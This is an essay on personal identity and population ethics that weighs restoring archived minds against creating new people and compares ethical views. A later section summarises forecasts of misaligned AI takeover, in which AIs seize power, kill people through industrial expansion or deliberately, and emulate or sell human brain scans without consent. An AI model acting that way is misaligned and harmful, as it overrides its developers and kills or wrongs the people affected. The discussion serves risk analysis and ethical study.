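Schwitzgebel also notes that, arguably, we love a particular person and not just anyone sufficiently similar. This would explain why a widower might find no comfort in an exact copy of his wife made that morning, but it doesn't show that the copy is someone else. If he came to believe that she was his wife, the same love would give him every reason to rush to the hospital. So his grief depends partly on what he already believes about identity, and we can't use it to determine whether the copy is his wife. Even if he is convinced that the old backup restored his wife, she doesn't remember their wedding, so they have lost that shared memory.

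## Whether restored or new people make up for the dead

A widower won't think that a stranger with an equally good life makes up for the loss of his wife. Someone who asks how much worse the catastrophe made the world may disagree, because from that point of view it is an open question whether it matters if the people who live afterwards are the same people who died.

Suppose the survivors have enough computers to run 500,000 minds for 40 years. They can restore group C from the archives or run 500,000 new people whose minds are not copies of anyone's. Either way, everyone on the computers would have 40 good years. We count each good year as one unit of welfare and suppose that each of the original million people had accumulated 40 units before the catastrophe. We also assume for now that running an archive resumes the dead person's life, and we leave out the remaining years of groups A and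 B.

On the total view, one outcome is better than another if it contains more welfare in total, whoever has it. Both sequels add 20 million units, so they are equally good.

The average view ranks outcomes by welfare per person, counting everyone who ever lives. If the survivors restore group C, half of the million people have 80 units each and the other half have 40, which gives an average of 60. If they create new people, 1.5 million people have 40 units each, and the average stays at 40.

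On a critical-level view, the value a life adds is its lifetime welfare minus a fixed positive level. Suppose that level is ten. Each life in group C has already had its ten units subtracted, so restoring the group adds the full 20 million. Each new person adds only 30 after the subtraction, for a total of 15 million.

On a person-affecting view, how much someone's welfare counts depends on whether that person exists now, or exists regardless of what we choose. The people in group C have lived regardless of what the survivors decide, while the new people will exist only if the survivors create them. So only the restored people's 20 million units count.

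| View | Restoring group C | Creating new people | Units each new person would need for a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 20 million more | 20 million more | 40 |
| Average | 60 per person | 40 per person | 100 |
| Critical level of ten | 20 million more | 15 million more | 50 |
| Person-affecting | 20 million that count | None that count | No number is enough |

All these figures for restoring group C, except the one for the total view, depend on the assumption that lives resume. If the emulations are new people who merely resemble the dead, the average is 40 in both sequels, the critical-level view gives 15 million for both, and the person-affecting view gives us no reason to prefer either. The total view's figure is independent of this assumption only if a life is worth the sum of its parts. If finishing a novel after a long interruption makes a whole life better than its two halves,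 the total also depends on whose life it is.

Person-affecting views may also disagree about the archives. If we give full weight only to people who exist now, someone who thinks that group C ceased to exist in the catastrophe must treat its members like the new people. If we give full weight to everyone who exists at some point regardless of what we choose, group C's members qualify, because each of them has already lived 40 years, whatever the survivors do.

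Many people feel strongly that prolonging a life is different from creating one. Kowalczyk discusses an example of Broome's in which doctors can save a premature baby, but doing so would lower her sibling's standard of living. In a parallel case, parents could have a second child, with the same effect on their first. The only difference is that the premature baby has already been alive for a short time, yet many would say that this is decisive. The people in Group C had already lived for 40 years, so those who care about the baby's few days should care even more about this, provided that the emulations really are the people who died.

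### Tutankhamun or somebody new

One reason to adopt a critical level is to avoid what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. This is the total view's implication that, for any population of people with wonderful lives, some much larger population would be better, even though everyone in it has a life barely worth living. For example, 81 million lives of one unit each contain more welfare than one million lives of 80 units each. With a critical level of ten, each of the 81 million lives counts as minus nine, so the larger population ranks lower.

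Critical-range views use a range of critical levels instead of a single one. On these views, one outcome is at least as good as another only if it does at least as well on every level in the range. If neither outcome is at least as good as the other, the two are incommensurable.

Thornley, in *Critical-Set Views, Biographical Identity, and the Long Term*, argues that questions about identity make both kinds of view hard to accept. He imagines a scientist, Mina, who has Tutankhamun's DNA and a record of his memories and desires. She can use them to make a duplicate, Tut\*, who would have a good life, or she can create a new person, Bukayo, whose life would be slightly better. Suppose Tutankhamun had ten units of welfare in ancient Egypt, Tut\* would have nine and Bukayo ten, and the critical level is four.

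| Mina's choice | Value with a critical level of four |
|---|---|
| Bukayo | (10 − 4) + (10 − 4) = 12 |
| Tut\*, if the pharaoh's life resumes | (10 + 9) − 4 = 15 |
| Tut\*, if a new life begins | (10 − 4) + (9 − 4) = 11 |

So creating Tut\* is better if the old life resumes, and creating Bukayo is better if a new life begins. On a critical range from zero to four, creating Bukayo is still better if a new life begins, but the two options are incommensurable if the old life resumes. On the total view, Mina should create Bukayo either way, since ten is more than nine.

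A tiny change may decide whether the old life resumes, which is a problem for a defender of critical levels, who could say that Mina just needs to find out whether it does. Thornley imagines a machine with settings up to 1,000. Higher settings replace more of a man's cells with somebody else's, as in Parfit's series of operations ending with Greta Garbo. The man, Emile, lives for five units before entering the machine, and whoever walks out lives for four. With a critical level of 4, the total value is 9 − 4, or 5, if this is one life, and (5 − 4) + (4 − 4), or 1, if it is two.

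If Emile had stayed out of the machine and lived for eight units, the value would have been 4, and with six units it would have been 2. So at some setting, replacing a few more cells changes the outcome from better than the eight-unit life to worse than the six-unit life. On the critical-range view, replacing the same few cells changes the outcome from better than both lives to incommensurable with both.

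Subtracting welfare by degrees is a more promising way to remove this drop than subtracting four units whenever two stretches of life are joined into one. Every moment is a stretch of life, so with a fixed subtraction we would lose four units with each new moment, and nearly all of us would be better off dying now. If Mina subtracts by degrees, she takes nothing from Tut\*'s nine units if he is just like the pharaoh, the full four if he is nothing like him, and something in between if he is partly like him. Tut\* is then the better choice if she subtracts less than three.

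Many philosophers reject the average view because it would make us study how well off the ancient Egyptians were before deciding which new lives to create. Critical-level views seemed to spare us this research, which was one of their main attractions. But finding the right critical level might also require facts about ancient lives, such as whether Tutankhamun liked honey.

A defender might answer that the more closely Tut\* resembles Tutankhamun, the more Mina's choice is like raising the dead, which is better than creating someone new. This sounds reasonable in the city, where engineers would want to know how good a scan was before calling anyone restored, but less so in Thornley's variation, where the pharaoh's life and the duplicate's both consist only of mild, unvarying pleasure. The duplicate has no novel to finish and nobody to recognise, yet on this view the value of the outcome still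 depends on the resemblance.

Mina can avoid the research if lives are like fires. Once a fire has gone out, a fire lit in the same place is a new one, however similar it looks. On this account, Tut\* is certainly a new person, and so is every emulation of group C. Restoring them would be worth 15 million units, the same as creating strangers.

However, a fire account has odd results for anyone whose existence has gaps. Thornley describes people with wonderful lives whose brains and bodies repeatedly blink out of existence for an instant. On a fire account, each blink ends a life, so the critical-level view subtracts its constant every time. With enough blinks, these people make the world worse than any given population in misery would. Emulations might have such gaps routinely. Suppose an operator switches a woman's emulation off for a moment every night for maintenance. If each gap ends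 a life, her 40 good years consist of 14,600 lives of one day each. With a critical level of ten, their value is 40 − 146,000, or −145,960, although she has had a very good time and never noticed the gaps.

Fission causes trouble for a critical-level view on any account of identity. Suppose a woman divides in two, and each successor enjoys one unit of welfare and then divides again, and so on. If we subtract at least four units for each division, the total falls by at least two each time, so a large enough family of happy successors is worse than any given population of awful lives. If we subtract nothing, we can divide a million people with wonderful lives into so many successors with lives barely worth living that the result counts as an improvement on this view. This is the Repugnant Conclusion, which the critical level was meant to avoid.

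### Restoring one woman half a million times

Thornley makes a parallel argument in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*. Person-affecting views treat some people as extra, such as those who exist only if we create them, and normally don't require us to create extra people with good lives. Hard versions forbid creating extra people when doing so harms someone who is not extra. Soft versions may permit it if the new lives are good enough. In the city, a hard view requires the survivors to restore group C, while a soft view may let them create strangers with good enough lives instead.

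To see how these views apply to fission, suppose that doctors can divide a woman called Anna into Lefty and Righty. In each option where she divides, Anna's row gives only her welfare before the division.

| | No division | Option A | Option B | Option C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 80 | 70 | 10 | 10 |
| Lefty | – | 100 | 90 | 60 |
| Righty | – | 100 | 10 | 60 |

Suppose the doctors decide not to divide her. If Lefty and Righty are both extra, a hard view implies that the doctors had to refuse option A, because it would leave Anna with 70 units instead of 80. But if fission preserves what matters, option A is better for Anna, since she continues into two wonderful lives. It would be strange for a view based on what is good for people to forbid something that is better for Anna and very good for everyone else.

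Treating only one successor as extra would be arbitrary, because the two are alike in every relevant way. We might instead give each half weight. Option A is then worth 170, but option C is worth 10 + 30 + 30 = 70, which is less than 80.

But option C seems better for Anna than not dividing, by reasoning much like Gustafsson and Kosonen's argument that two successors are better than one. With Lefty alone, option B would give her 100 units instead of 80, and as Tim Campbell and Robert Nozick have pointed out, she would gain nothing by bribing the surgeon to drop the other half of her brain. Option C is better than option B because Righty gains 50 units and Lefty loses only 30. So the half-weight view can also forbid what is better for Anna.

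The remaining possibility is that neither successor is extra and both have full weight. Person-affecting views then have the same problems as the total view. If we add up welfare in the usual way, they imply that we should divide a small happy population into a vast number of people whose lives are barely worth living.

This matters for the city because emulations are easy to copy. Instead of restoring each of the 500,000 people in group C once, the survivors could restore one woman 500,000 times. If none of her copies is extra, both options add 20 million units that count. If each of her copies would have 41 good years, and the others only 40, the survivors ought to leave 499,999 people in storage. The total view implies the same, but many people choose a person-affecting view to avoid such conclusions.

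The paper also describes people who reproduce by dividing every 70 years, somewhat like amoebae. If they survive until the Earth becomes uninhabitable in a billion years, there will be 10¹⁷ wonderful stretches of life. The eight billion people alive now can very slightly raise the probability of that future by making their own lives barely worth living. If successors have full weight, this sacrifice becomes obligatory even for a tiny increase in probability. The paper puts the required increase at eight in ten million, but dividing eight billion by 10¹⁷ gives eight in a hundred million.

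One reader of *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* replies that dividing a happy population is worse for nobody, and compares it to giving someone an extraordinarily long life that is barely worth living at each moment. If we think such a life is no better than a shorter, wonderful one, the reader argues, we should object to adding up welfare within a life rather than to person-affecting views. Thornley answers this kind of defence by saying that we must also consider the successors, each of whom has a mediocre life and is fully connected to somebody who could have had a wonderful one.

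The same reader suggests giving full weight to the best-off successor and less to each of the others. If each counts half as much as the one before, option B is worth 105 and option C is worth 100, so both are better than not dividing. Half a million copies of one woman, each with 40 units, would together be worth just under 80, so the survivors would have no reason to prefer them to the rest of group C. This seems to be the best of the replies, but it gives almost no weight to the later copies. The twentieth would count about 1/500,000 as much as the first, although her life is just as good.

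Even if both kinds of view handled fission equally badly, person-affecting views would have other difficulties. Suppose we can create either a healthy person with 100 units of welfare or a different, unhealthy person with one unit. Narrow person-affecting views allow us to create either, because each person would exist only if we created them.

### What an empty question can decide

Thornley also gives a much shorter argument for people who agree with Parfit that questions about identity are empty. He has some sympathy for it, but his main arguments don't depend on it. Applied to person-affecting views, it runs as follows:

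1. On these views, what we ought to do can depend on whether a person exists now, or exists whatever we choose.
2. Whether a person does so can depend on who is identical to whom.
3. Questions about identity are empty, which means that we can stipulate answers to them but never discover any.
4. What we ought to do can't depend on the answer to an empty question.
5. So person-affecting views are false.

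A similar argument applies to critical-level views, with the value of outcomes in place of obligations. With a critical level of ten, restoring group C is worth five million units more if their lives resume than if new ones begin. The fourth premise is easy to believe when we think of the registrar who decides whether emulations inherit the property of the dead, because it would be absurd if the registrar could improve the world by five million units by changing a form.

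The third premise is more controversial, and anyone who believes in a further fact about identity will reject it. Kowalczyk rejects Parfit's account of emptiness on logical grounds. Suppose someone claims that it is neither true nor false that Derek survives an operation. If it isn't true that he survives, then he doesn't survive. If it isn't false, then it is not the case that he doesn't survive. The claim therefore leads to a contradiction. Stipulating an answer doesn't help either. If the registrar rules that "the same person" includes emulations, he has given the words a new use without answering the relatives' question.

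Another possible reply is that obligations depend directly on degrees of memory, character or physical continuity, rather than on identity. Because we could discover these facts, the argument about empty questions would no longer apply, but Mina would again have to investigate the pharaoh's taste for honey.

### Sacrifices and distant operations

Kowalczyk rejects Parfit's argument about emptiness but agrees that identity is morally unimportant. One of his own arguments starts from the principle that it is bad when people suffer burdens, through no fault of their own, without benefit in return. In his example, Derek undergoes something painful so that whoever later has the left half of his brain will be better off. Surgeons on Earth then successfully transplant the left half. The right half goes to a hospital on Mars, and all contact with Mars is lost.

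If the operation on Mars failed, Derek survives on Earth and benefits from his own sacrifice. If it succeeded, then on many theories he no longer exists, and the benefit went to someone else. We would have to fly to Mars to find out whether his suffering on Earth was bad in this way, even though nothing that happened there affected him. Kowalczyk thinks badness can't depend on distant events like this, so we should reject the principle.

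Other theories of fission don't solve the problem. On Multiple Occupancy, a miserable patient may be one miserable person or two, depending on an operation many years later. According to Kowalczyk, Campbell makes the related objection that this view double-counts the welfare at a single time.

We could also say that Derek survives in two places at once, so that Lefty and Righty are the same person. Years later, Lefty needs a bone graft and Righty is a possible donor. If Righty's half of the brain came from Derek, taking the bone would hurt and help the same man. But if the original half was lost before the operation and an exact replica appeared in its place by chance, the donor is somebody else. The two men may now be strangers in either case, and it is hard to see how this detail of an old operation could make the graft any worse.

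His other argument compares identity with mass. In Newton's physics, momentum is mass times velocity, and a body's mass is the same for every observer. Einstein's theory implies that no quantity has both properties. Momentum is relativistic mass times velocity, while rest mass is the same for every observer, and neither is a better candidate for what Newton meant. Once we understand both quantities, asking which is really mass tells us nothing important. Kowalczyk thinks that fission shows the same about personal identity. Several relations each have some of the properties we expect identity to have, but none has all of them, and nothing of moral importance can depend on which one we call identity.

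This comparison is less convincing for group C than for Anna, because nobody in group C has divided. Kowalczyk himself says that the argument doesn't apply to the middle cases between one person and Greta Garbo. The argument about Mars is meant to be more general. If it succeeds, how we group moments of experience into lives never affects how good or bad anything is.

That would make the total view easier to accept. Suppose ten billion people live for 100 good years each, but something like brainwashing every year leaves their lives with little psychological unity. In a second world, 365 trillion people each live for one good day. Both worlds contain the same number of good days, so if it doesn't matter how the days are grouped into lives, the worlds seem about equally good. Making the people who live for a day slightly happier would then make the second world better than the first, although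 their lives are arguably so short as to be barely worth living. This is a case of the Repugnant Conclusion, but Kowalczyk thinks we can no longer condemn it for that reason alone.

He leaves open the possibility that, besides the total, it matters how moments are related to one another, for instance when someone achieves something after a long struggle. This could be a reason to restore group C even if identity is unimportant. A restored woman could finish the novel she had started and recognise her husband, which a new person could not do.

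### Whether the total view makes people replaceable

Critics of the total view will say that its verdict on the city shows what is wrong with it. It seems to treat people as containers of welfare that we can replace without loss. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics*, many of us see a moral difference between maximising welfare within a life and maximising it across lives. Someone who goes to the dentist suffers for her own later benefit. If we impose the same pain on her for a stranger's benefit, we ignore that they are separate people. Similarly, a stranger's 40 good years don't compensate a woman in group C for the 40 she has lost.

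Parfit thought that his account of identity weakened this objection, because the boundaries between people are less deep than we suppose. Steuwer (2020), in *Why It Does Not Matter What Matters*, argues that Parfit was wrong to move from that account to an impersonal ethics. One could resist this move by drawing the boundaries with relation R. The woman's restored emulation would remember her life and continue her plans, and the stranger would do neither. The woman and the stranger therefore remain separate in a way that seems important, whether or not there is any deep fact about identity.

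Chappell and Meissner (2023), in *The separateness of persons objection*, distinguish three interpretations of the complaint and discuss how utilitarians can respond to each. In the city case, a defender of the total view could reply that equal value doesn't make people interchangeable. If a lifeguard can save only one of two drowning children, she may think that neither choice is better than the other. She can still grieve for the particular child she didn't save, whereas nobody grieves for a £20 note after exchanging it for another. Similarly, the defender can say that each person's welfare matters for that person's own sake, and that choosing the strangers would be a terrible loss to group C.

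This is a good answer to the charge that the total view leaves no room for caring about individuals, but the view still implies the same choice. If the new people would live for 41 good years each, their sequel contains half a million more units, and a defender who chooses it won't restore anyone, however much they grieve. In practice, side effects might change the sum, because many of the survivors are the husbands, mothers and friends of people in group C, and their happiness at a reunion would also count. But a complaint on behalf of the woman in storage shouldn't depend on whether her relatives survived.

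A stronger reply separates how good an outcome is from what we ought to do. *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* points out that we can avoid some unwelcome implications of the total view by denying that we must always do what is best. The archive may have promised group C that somebody would restore them if possible. The survivors could then admit that the strangers' sequel would be slightly better and still think they owe it to group C to keep the promise.

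### Peace, a war that kills 99% and a war that kills everyone

Near the end of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see a greater difference between peace and the 99% war than between the two wars. Parfit believed the difference between the two wars is very much greater, because only the war that kills everyone would end human history.

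With eight billion people alive, a war that kills 99% of them kills 7.92 billion, and a war that kills everyone kills another 80 million. Suppose that the survivors of the 99% war would eventually rebuild, and that 10¹⁷ people would live after them. On the total view, if all these lives are about equally good, the difference between the two wars is more than ten million times as great as the difference between peace and the 99% war. On a person-affecting view that counts only people alive now, the difference between peace and the 99% war is 99 times as great as the difference between the two wars.

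Both views have uncomfortable implications. The total view can make the deaths of nearly eight billion people seem negligible. A hard person-affecting view implies that a man must not scratch his finger even if there will be no future generations unless he does, and everyone alive will have a wonderful life either way. Scratching it would cause him a small pain for the sake of people who need never exist.

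The average and critical-level views give different answers again. If future lives would be no better than the average so far, their absence doesn't lower the average. With a critical level, future lives count for less, so improving them becomes more important in comparison with making sure that they happen. Thornley illustrates this with a donor who can either reduce the risk of human extinction this century from 10% to 9.9% or, if humanity survives, raise the average welfare of 10¹⁶ future people from 10 to 10.01. (The paper gives the lower risk as 9.99%, but its calculations use 9.9%.)

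| | Expected value of reducing the risk | Expected value of raising welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Total view | 9.01 × 10¹⁶ | 9.009 × 10¹⁶ |
| Critical level of four | 5.406 × 10¹⁶ | 5.409 × 10¹⁶ |

The total view narrowly favours reducing the risk, and the critical-level view narrowly favours raising welfare.

Suppose that a war destroys every human body but leaves a perfect archive of everyone in a vault. If nobody will ever run the archives, then on the total view this war is as bad as the one that kills everyone, because the vault will never contain any welfare. On Merkle's criterion, nobody in the vault is dead as long as the archives last, so the war has a death toll of zero on the day it happens and still causes the loss of the entire future.

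If a machine will run 80 million of the archives next century, and their emulations can found a lasting society, then on the total view the war is roughly as bad as the one that kills 99%, whether or not the emulations are the people who died. On a person-affecting view, the machine saves 80 million victims if the emulations are the same people, but if they are new people, their good lives give us no reason to build it.

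The city differs from both of these wars because some of its people never stop living. Even if the city contained all of humanity, 1,000 people would survive in their own bodies and 99,000 emulations would be running. As long as they can continue their society, leaving group C in storage makes the catastrophe much worse for half a million people but doesn't make it the war that ends history.

The archives become far more important if there are no other survivors and it is uncertain whether anyone will find the archives. Suppose there is one chance in a million that someone will find the vault and restart humanity, and that 10¹⁷ people would then live. The expected number of future lives is 100 billion, more than 12 times the number of people who were alive when the war began. On the total view, putting the vault where someone might find it would therefore be worth a great deal. If it is certain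 that nobody will find it, the archives add no more value than an empty vault.

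## How forecasts of AI takeover count stored and emulated people

Forecasters of AI takeover disagree about whether AI systems that seized control of the world would kill everyone. Part of the disagreement is about how to count people whose bodies died but whose brains the systems had recorded. That outcome would be similar to a war that leaves only a vault of archives.

In Redwood Research's 2025 *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt states a rule for counting stored and emulated people. He considers a takeover in which misaligned AIs, which act flagrantly against their developers' intentions, gain effectively all power. He guesses that about 50% of people now alive would die in expectation, with about a 25% chance of human extinction. He describes the notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative.

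### How half of humanity might die

Greenblatt considers three causes of death. AIs might kill people to seize or keep power. Once in power, they might expand their industry so quickly that it killed people as a side effect, for example by boiling the oceans. They might also want to kill people, or to alter them so drastically that it amounted to killing them.

| Cause | Chance that many people die | Chance of extinction |
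|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% |
| A desire to kill or drastically alter people | 8% | 4% |
| Seizing and keeping power | No figure, but 25% of people die on average | 5% |

The last row assumes that industrial expansion hasn't already caused extinction. Overall, Greenblatt puts the chance of extinction at about 25%. In the other 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die, which adds 26 percentage points and brings the expected share of people who die to roughly half.

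The estimate for industrial expansion depends on how much AIs would have to give up to spare people. Greenblatt thinks that moving everyone into shelters would probably delay the expansion by less than a month, and that the AIs would lose less than a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. An AI could accept that loss if it cared very slightly about humans, or if it expected others, such as an alien civilisation, to reward it for keeping them alive. He puts the chance of some such motive at perhaps 85%. The motive might still be too weak, for example if rival AIs were racing each other, so he estimates a chance of about 70% that it would exist and be strong enough.

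One reader objected that a billionth of the reachable universe could still be a whole galaxy, and that an AI that slightly preferred a world with humans in it might always find a better use for that galaxy. In the same way, a shopper who values peaches at five dollars and apples at five cents spends all her money on peaches, rather than 1% of it on apples. Greenblatt replied that by slight caring he meant a willingness to give up a tiny share of one's resources, however much that share could buy. He added that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. People seem to care in this way, but it is much less clear that a misaligned AI would.

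Another reader doubted that many takeovers would kill close to half of humanity. Most airliner accidents kill nobody, and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. This reader expected takeovers to fall at similar extremes, and put expected deaths at about 89% of humanity. As with group C's archives, the average may be 50% even if an outcome near 50% hardly ever happens.

### A rule about consent

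Greenblatt's figures also depend on what he counts as a death. He counts people as dead if an AI scans and emulates their brains without their consent, unless they would be fine with it on reflection. He also counts them as dead if an AI turns them into someone extremely different without their informed consent, for instance by rewiring their brains to approve of it. He counts a takeover as causing extinction if it causes every human to die, in this sense, within 300 years.

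Greenblatt doesn't think the rule about emulations makes much difference to his numbers. An AI that wanted to preserve people would have to round them up whether it planned to shelter them or scan them, and he expects the delays to be comparable. An AI that cared about people at all could therefore let them keep their bodies, and most of the survivors in his estimate do. Suppose that four billion of eight billion people survived, a tenth of them as emulations who objected to being emulated. Applying the rule would lower the count of survivors to 3.6 billion and raise the death toll from 50% to 55%.

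The rule matters more if hardly anyone keeps their body. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would almost certainly kill us all. In a reply to Greenblatt, Soares said that an AI's weak preferences about humans would probably become distorted, and that keeping existing people alive probably wouldn't be the best way to satisfy those preferences. He thought it unlikely that an AI would make backups of people and sell the backups to aliens, and he expected that doing so would usually involve a step most people would call death.

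In that case, Soares wrote, the traditional concept of death "gets dodgy". An AI might sell several copies of the same person, and the buyers might leave them unrun for billions of years or distort their minds before running them. He considers all this a tangent, too exotic and too much like death to need a caveat in a basic warning, though he is happy to acknowledge it.

The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* takes the same position. It describes the sale of records to aliens as the most plausible story its authors know in which humanity survives. Another page, *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, compares the book's title to shouting at a friend who is about to drink poison that it will kill them, even though a brilliant doctor might save them and leave them paralysed from the neck down.

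Suppose nobody's body survives a takeover, but in one takeover out of ten, aliens eventually run everyone's records. The expected number of survivors is then 800 million if the emulations are the people who died, and zero if they are not. The choice of definition changes the number of survivors somewhat in Greenblatt's estimate, but on Soares's picture it may determine whether anyone survives.

Readers on a forum argued about whether this makes "everyone dies" false. One said that most reasonable people would see little difference between an AI killing everyone and an AI keeping some people as brain scans that it might treat cruelly. Others replied that "killed or worse" is a different claim from "killed", and that anyone who predicts the death of literally everyone should be ready to defend that prediction. Another reader suggested that the two sides were imagining different survivors, with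 some thinking of brain states on a hard drive and others of people living fairly ordinary lives on Earth under AI surveillance. People living on Earth would make the prediction false on any theory of identity, while stored brain states would do so only on a view such as Merkle's, which counts people as not dead while the information survives.

The phrase "or worse" also depends on an assumption about identity. If an AI torments a woman's emulation, this is worse than death for her only if the emulation is her, or continues her in the way that matters. If the emulation is somebody else, tormenting it is still a terrible thing to do, but the woman herself has died and is not being tormented.

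### How acceptance could settle a death

Suppose half of the 99,000 people in group B would accept being emulated. Under Greenblatt's rule, the city's survivors are these 49,500 people and the 1,000 in group A. If we count everyone whose record isn't running as dead, the toll is 949,500. If somebody later ran all of group C's archives and half of that group accepted too, it would fall to 699,500.

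Suppose the same machine scanned a married couple in group B a minute apart. The husband regarded scanning as a way to travel, and the wife regarded it as death. Their emulations wake up side by side, and both ask about their children. The rule implies that the husband survived and the wife died. But the machine treated them identically, so it is hard to see how their beliefs about scanning could make that difference.

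Consent doesn't normally affect whether someone is dead. A patient who asks for euthanasia still dies, and a patient whom doctors save against his will is still alive.

One explanation is that our attitudes partly determine what we can survive. Braddon-Mitchell and West developed a view of this kind in *Temporal phase pluralism* (2001). In *Conativism about Personal Identity*, Braddon-Mitchell and Miller defend a version that depends on each individual's own attitudes. They imagine Martha, who thinks she can survive teletransportation, and Phyllida, who thinks she can't. The two women agree that there are no souls, and they agree about what the machine does and how the person who steps out is related to the person who stepped in, so it is hard to say what fact they still disagree about. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller conclude that both can be right about themselves.

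On this view, Martha survives the trip because she has this kind of concern for whoever arrives with her psychology, whereas we would normally say that she looks forward to her arrival because she will survive. She can't choose such attitudes, so she can't make herself survive on a whim. The attitudes also have to be compatible with ideal rationality and relevant knowledge. That condition is close to Greenblatt's "on reflection", and it would exclude a man's fear of the scanner if he had it only because he misunderstood how the scanner worked.

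This would explain how the husband could survive and his wife die. But it also raises the question of whose attitudes count, because the wife's emulation may have no doubt that she is the same woman. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller accept that people at different times can disagree in this way. From the point of view of the woman who entered the scanner, nobody who woke up was her, but from the emulation's point of view, she is that woman. Nothing settles which of them is right, so the newspaper would have to choose a point of view before printing a toll. The toll is 949,500 if reporters go by what the residents thought that morning, and closer to 900,000 if they go by the emulations, most of whom would presumably say they had survived.

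Braddon-Mitchell and West also think a community's customs help determine whether someone survives. If only customs counted, everyone in group B, including the couple, would share the same fate. Half of the group could be dead and half alive only if individual attitudes mattered too.

Greenblatt's rule and the attitude theory also give different answers about some people, because a person can agree to something without expecting to survive it.

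| What a resident thinks of being emulated | Greenblatt's rule | If attitudes fix identity |
|---|---|---|
| "It would be me, and I'd like that" | Alive | Alive |
| "It would be me, and I'd hate living in a computer" | Dead | Alive |
| "It would be somebody else, but I'm glad he'd raise my children" | Alive | Dead |
| "It would be somebody else, and I object" | Dead | Dead |

In the second row, Greenblatt explicitly counts people as dead if they can't accept being emulated because they strongly dislike what happens to them afterwards. But a person has to exist to dislike what is happening to them, so in this case at least, the rule doesn't seem to be about whether the person has ceased to exist.

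Perhaps, then, the rule counts wrongs rather than deaths. If an AI scans someone against her will, she may consider that as bad as being killed, and her consent would remove at least part of the wrong. This fits Greenblatt's decision to count some unwanted alterations of the mind as deaths. It also explains why the husband and wife receive different verdicts after the same scan, just as the same operation can be a treatment for one patient and an assault on another. A count of wrongs can easily differ from a count of deaths, since shooting someone who has a recent backup could be a serious wrong even if she lost very little.

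However, the rule doesn't count every wrong of this size. Greenblatt says that living people could suffer outcomes other than death that are as bad or worse. The rule would count a man as alive if an AI tortured him in his own body, but as dead if it tortured his unwilling emulation, even though the wrongs are very similar.

How an AI obtains consent matters on either interpretation. One reader imagined an AI that manoeuvred everyone into choosing between death, a bare existence and a much more comfortable life as an upload. Most people would choose to be uploaded, but the reader thought their consent would be ambiguous at best. If the rule is about wrongs, such pressure should count against the AI. If identity depends on attitudes, a person's survival depends on whether they sincerely regard the emulation as a continuation of themselves, regardless of who limited their choices.

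The rule in Redwood Research's notes covers people whom an AI scans and emulates, but doesn't mention archives that never run. When a reader raised the possibility, Greenblatt agreed that uploads count as deaths if they stay paused forever. He added that running some of them would take such a small share of cosmic resources that anyone with a motive to do it probably would. The city has far fewer resources, so his argument gives little reassurance to group C.

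His answer also brings back the main problem with defining death as permanent. Suppose an AI destroys every human body and stores records of people who would all accept being emulated. Whether humanity became extinct within 300 years could then depend on whether aliens buy the records a billion years later.

### Preserving brains while AI waits

Stored people also matter in a debate about how fast to build AI. About 170,000 people die every day, and some AI developers say that their systems may soon cure most diseases. If so, each year of delay could lead to roughly 62 million deaths. In August 2026, one of the researchers who had surveyed neuroscientists and physicians about preserved brains answered that we could preserve dying people instead. If they had a reasonable chance of revival, we would have less reason to risk building dangerous AI to save them.

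A simple model allows us to estimate how much difference this makes. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to having risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal. He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence succeeded, medicine could hold everyone's risk of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If it failed, everyone would die at once. Where *x* is the probability of failure, launching immediately gives a longer life expectancy than never launching if:

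(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, so *x* < 97%

Now suppose that everyone who dies without superintelligence is preserved, and that each has a 25% chance of revival to the same 1,400 years. Never launching then gives an expected 40 + 0.25 × 1,400 = 390 years, and launching is better only if:

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 390, so *x* < 72%

In this model, each percentage point added to the chance of revival lowers the threshold by one point. The drop is proportionally larger if superintelligence would extend our lives less. If success or revival gave people only 60 years instead of 1,400, the threshold would be 33% without preservation and about 8% with it.

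The 72% figure depends on several generous assumptions. It uses the physicians' estimate of the chance that revival is possible as the chance that revival will happen. If there were only a 50% chance that anyone would carry out a revival that was possible, the threshold would be 85%. The calculation also assumes that everyone has access to good preservation, and that a world that never builds superintelligence can still learn to revive people and keep them alive for 1,400 years.

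The simple model also gives a year of life in the distant future the same weight as next year. Bostrom's later models often discount future years at 3% a year. With that discount added, and revivals a century from now, preservation lowers the threshold only from about 44% to about 43%. Anyone who discounts the future that steeply has little reason to give preservation much weight, but also much less reason to hurry for the sake of 1,400 years of life.

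The argument for preservation concerns postponing superintelligence, not giving it up forever. If each person who died during a delay had a 25% chance of revival, then on the same generous assumptions 62 million deaths would be about as bad as 46.5 million deaths without preservation. Waiting would do less harm, but still a great deal. Bostrom considers a much larger improvement, in which the death rate falls to its post-superintelligence level as soon as the technology is ready. With a 3% discount rate, this makes the best pause longer, but not dramatically, partly because he expects safety research to progress fastest soon after that point. With a lower discount rate and a high initial risk, the best pause can be much longer.

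Bostrom leaves digital minds with moral status out of the paper, along with aliens and other considerations he calls "arcane". He mentions mind uploading with regular backups only as something that could extend life even further. The advocate of preservation finds this odd in a paper that treats superintelligence as mundane. If superintelligence could reverse ageing in a living body, it might also restore a well-preserved brain, and he thinks uploading one would be considerably easier.

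How we count deaths also affects *x*, because Bostrom lets it stand for the expected share of people who die. Suppose the chance of a takeover is 40% and nothing else can go wrong. Then *x* is 20% if half of humanity would die in a takeover, as Greenblatt estimates, and 40% if everyone would. But the survivors of a takeover might not get their 1,400 years, so a lower value of *x* may make launching look better than it is.

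One critic pointed out that this reading makes a 97% chance of killing everyone equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would refuse the second option, even though it leaves survivors who could have descendants. Bostrom replied that the model only compares life expectancies and doesn't show that a 97% risk is acceptable.

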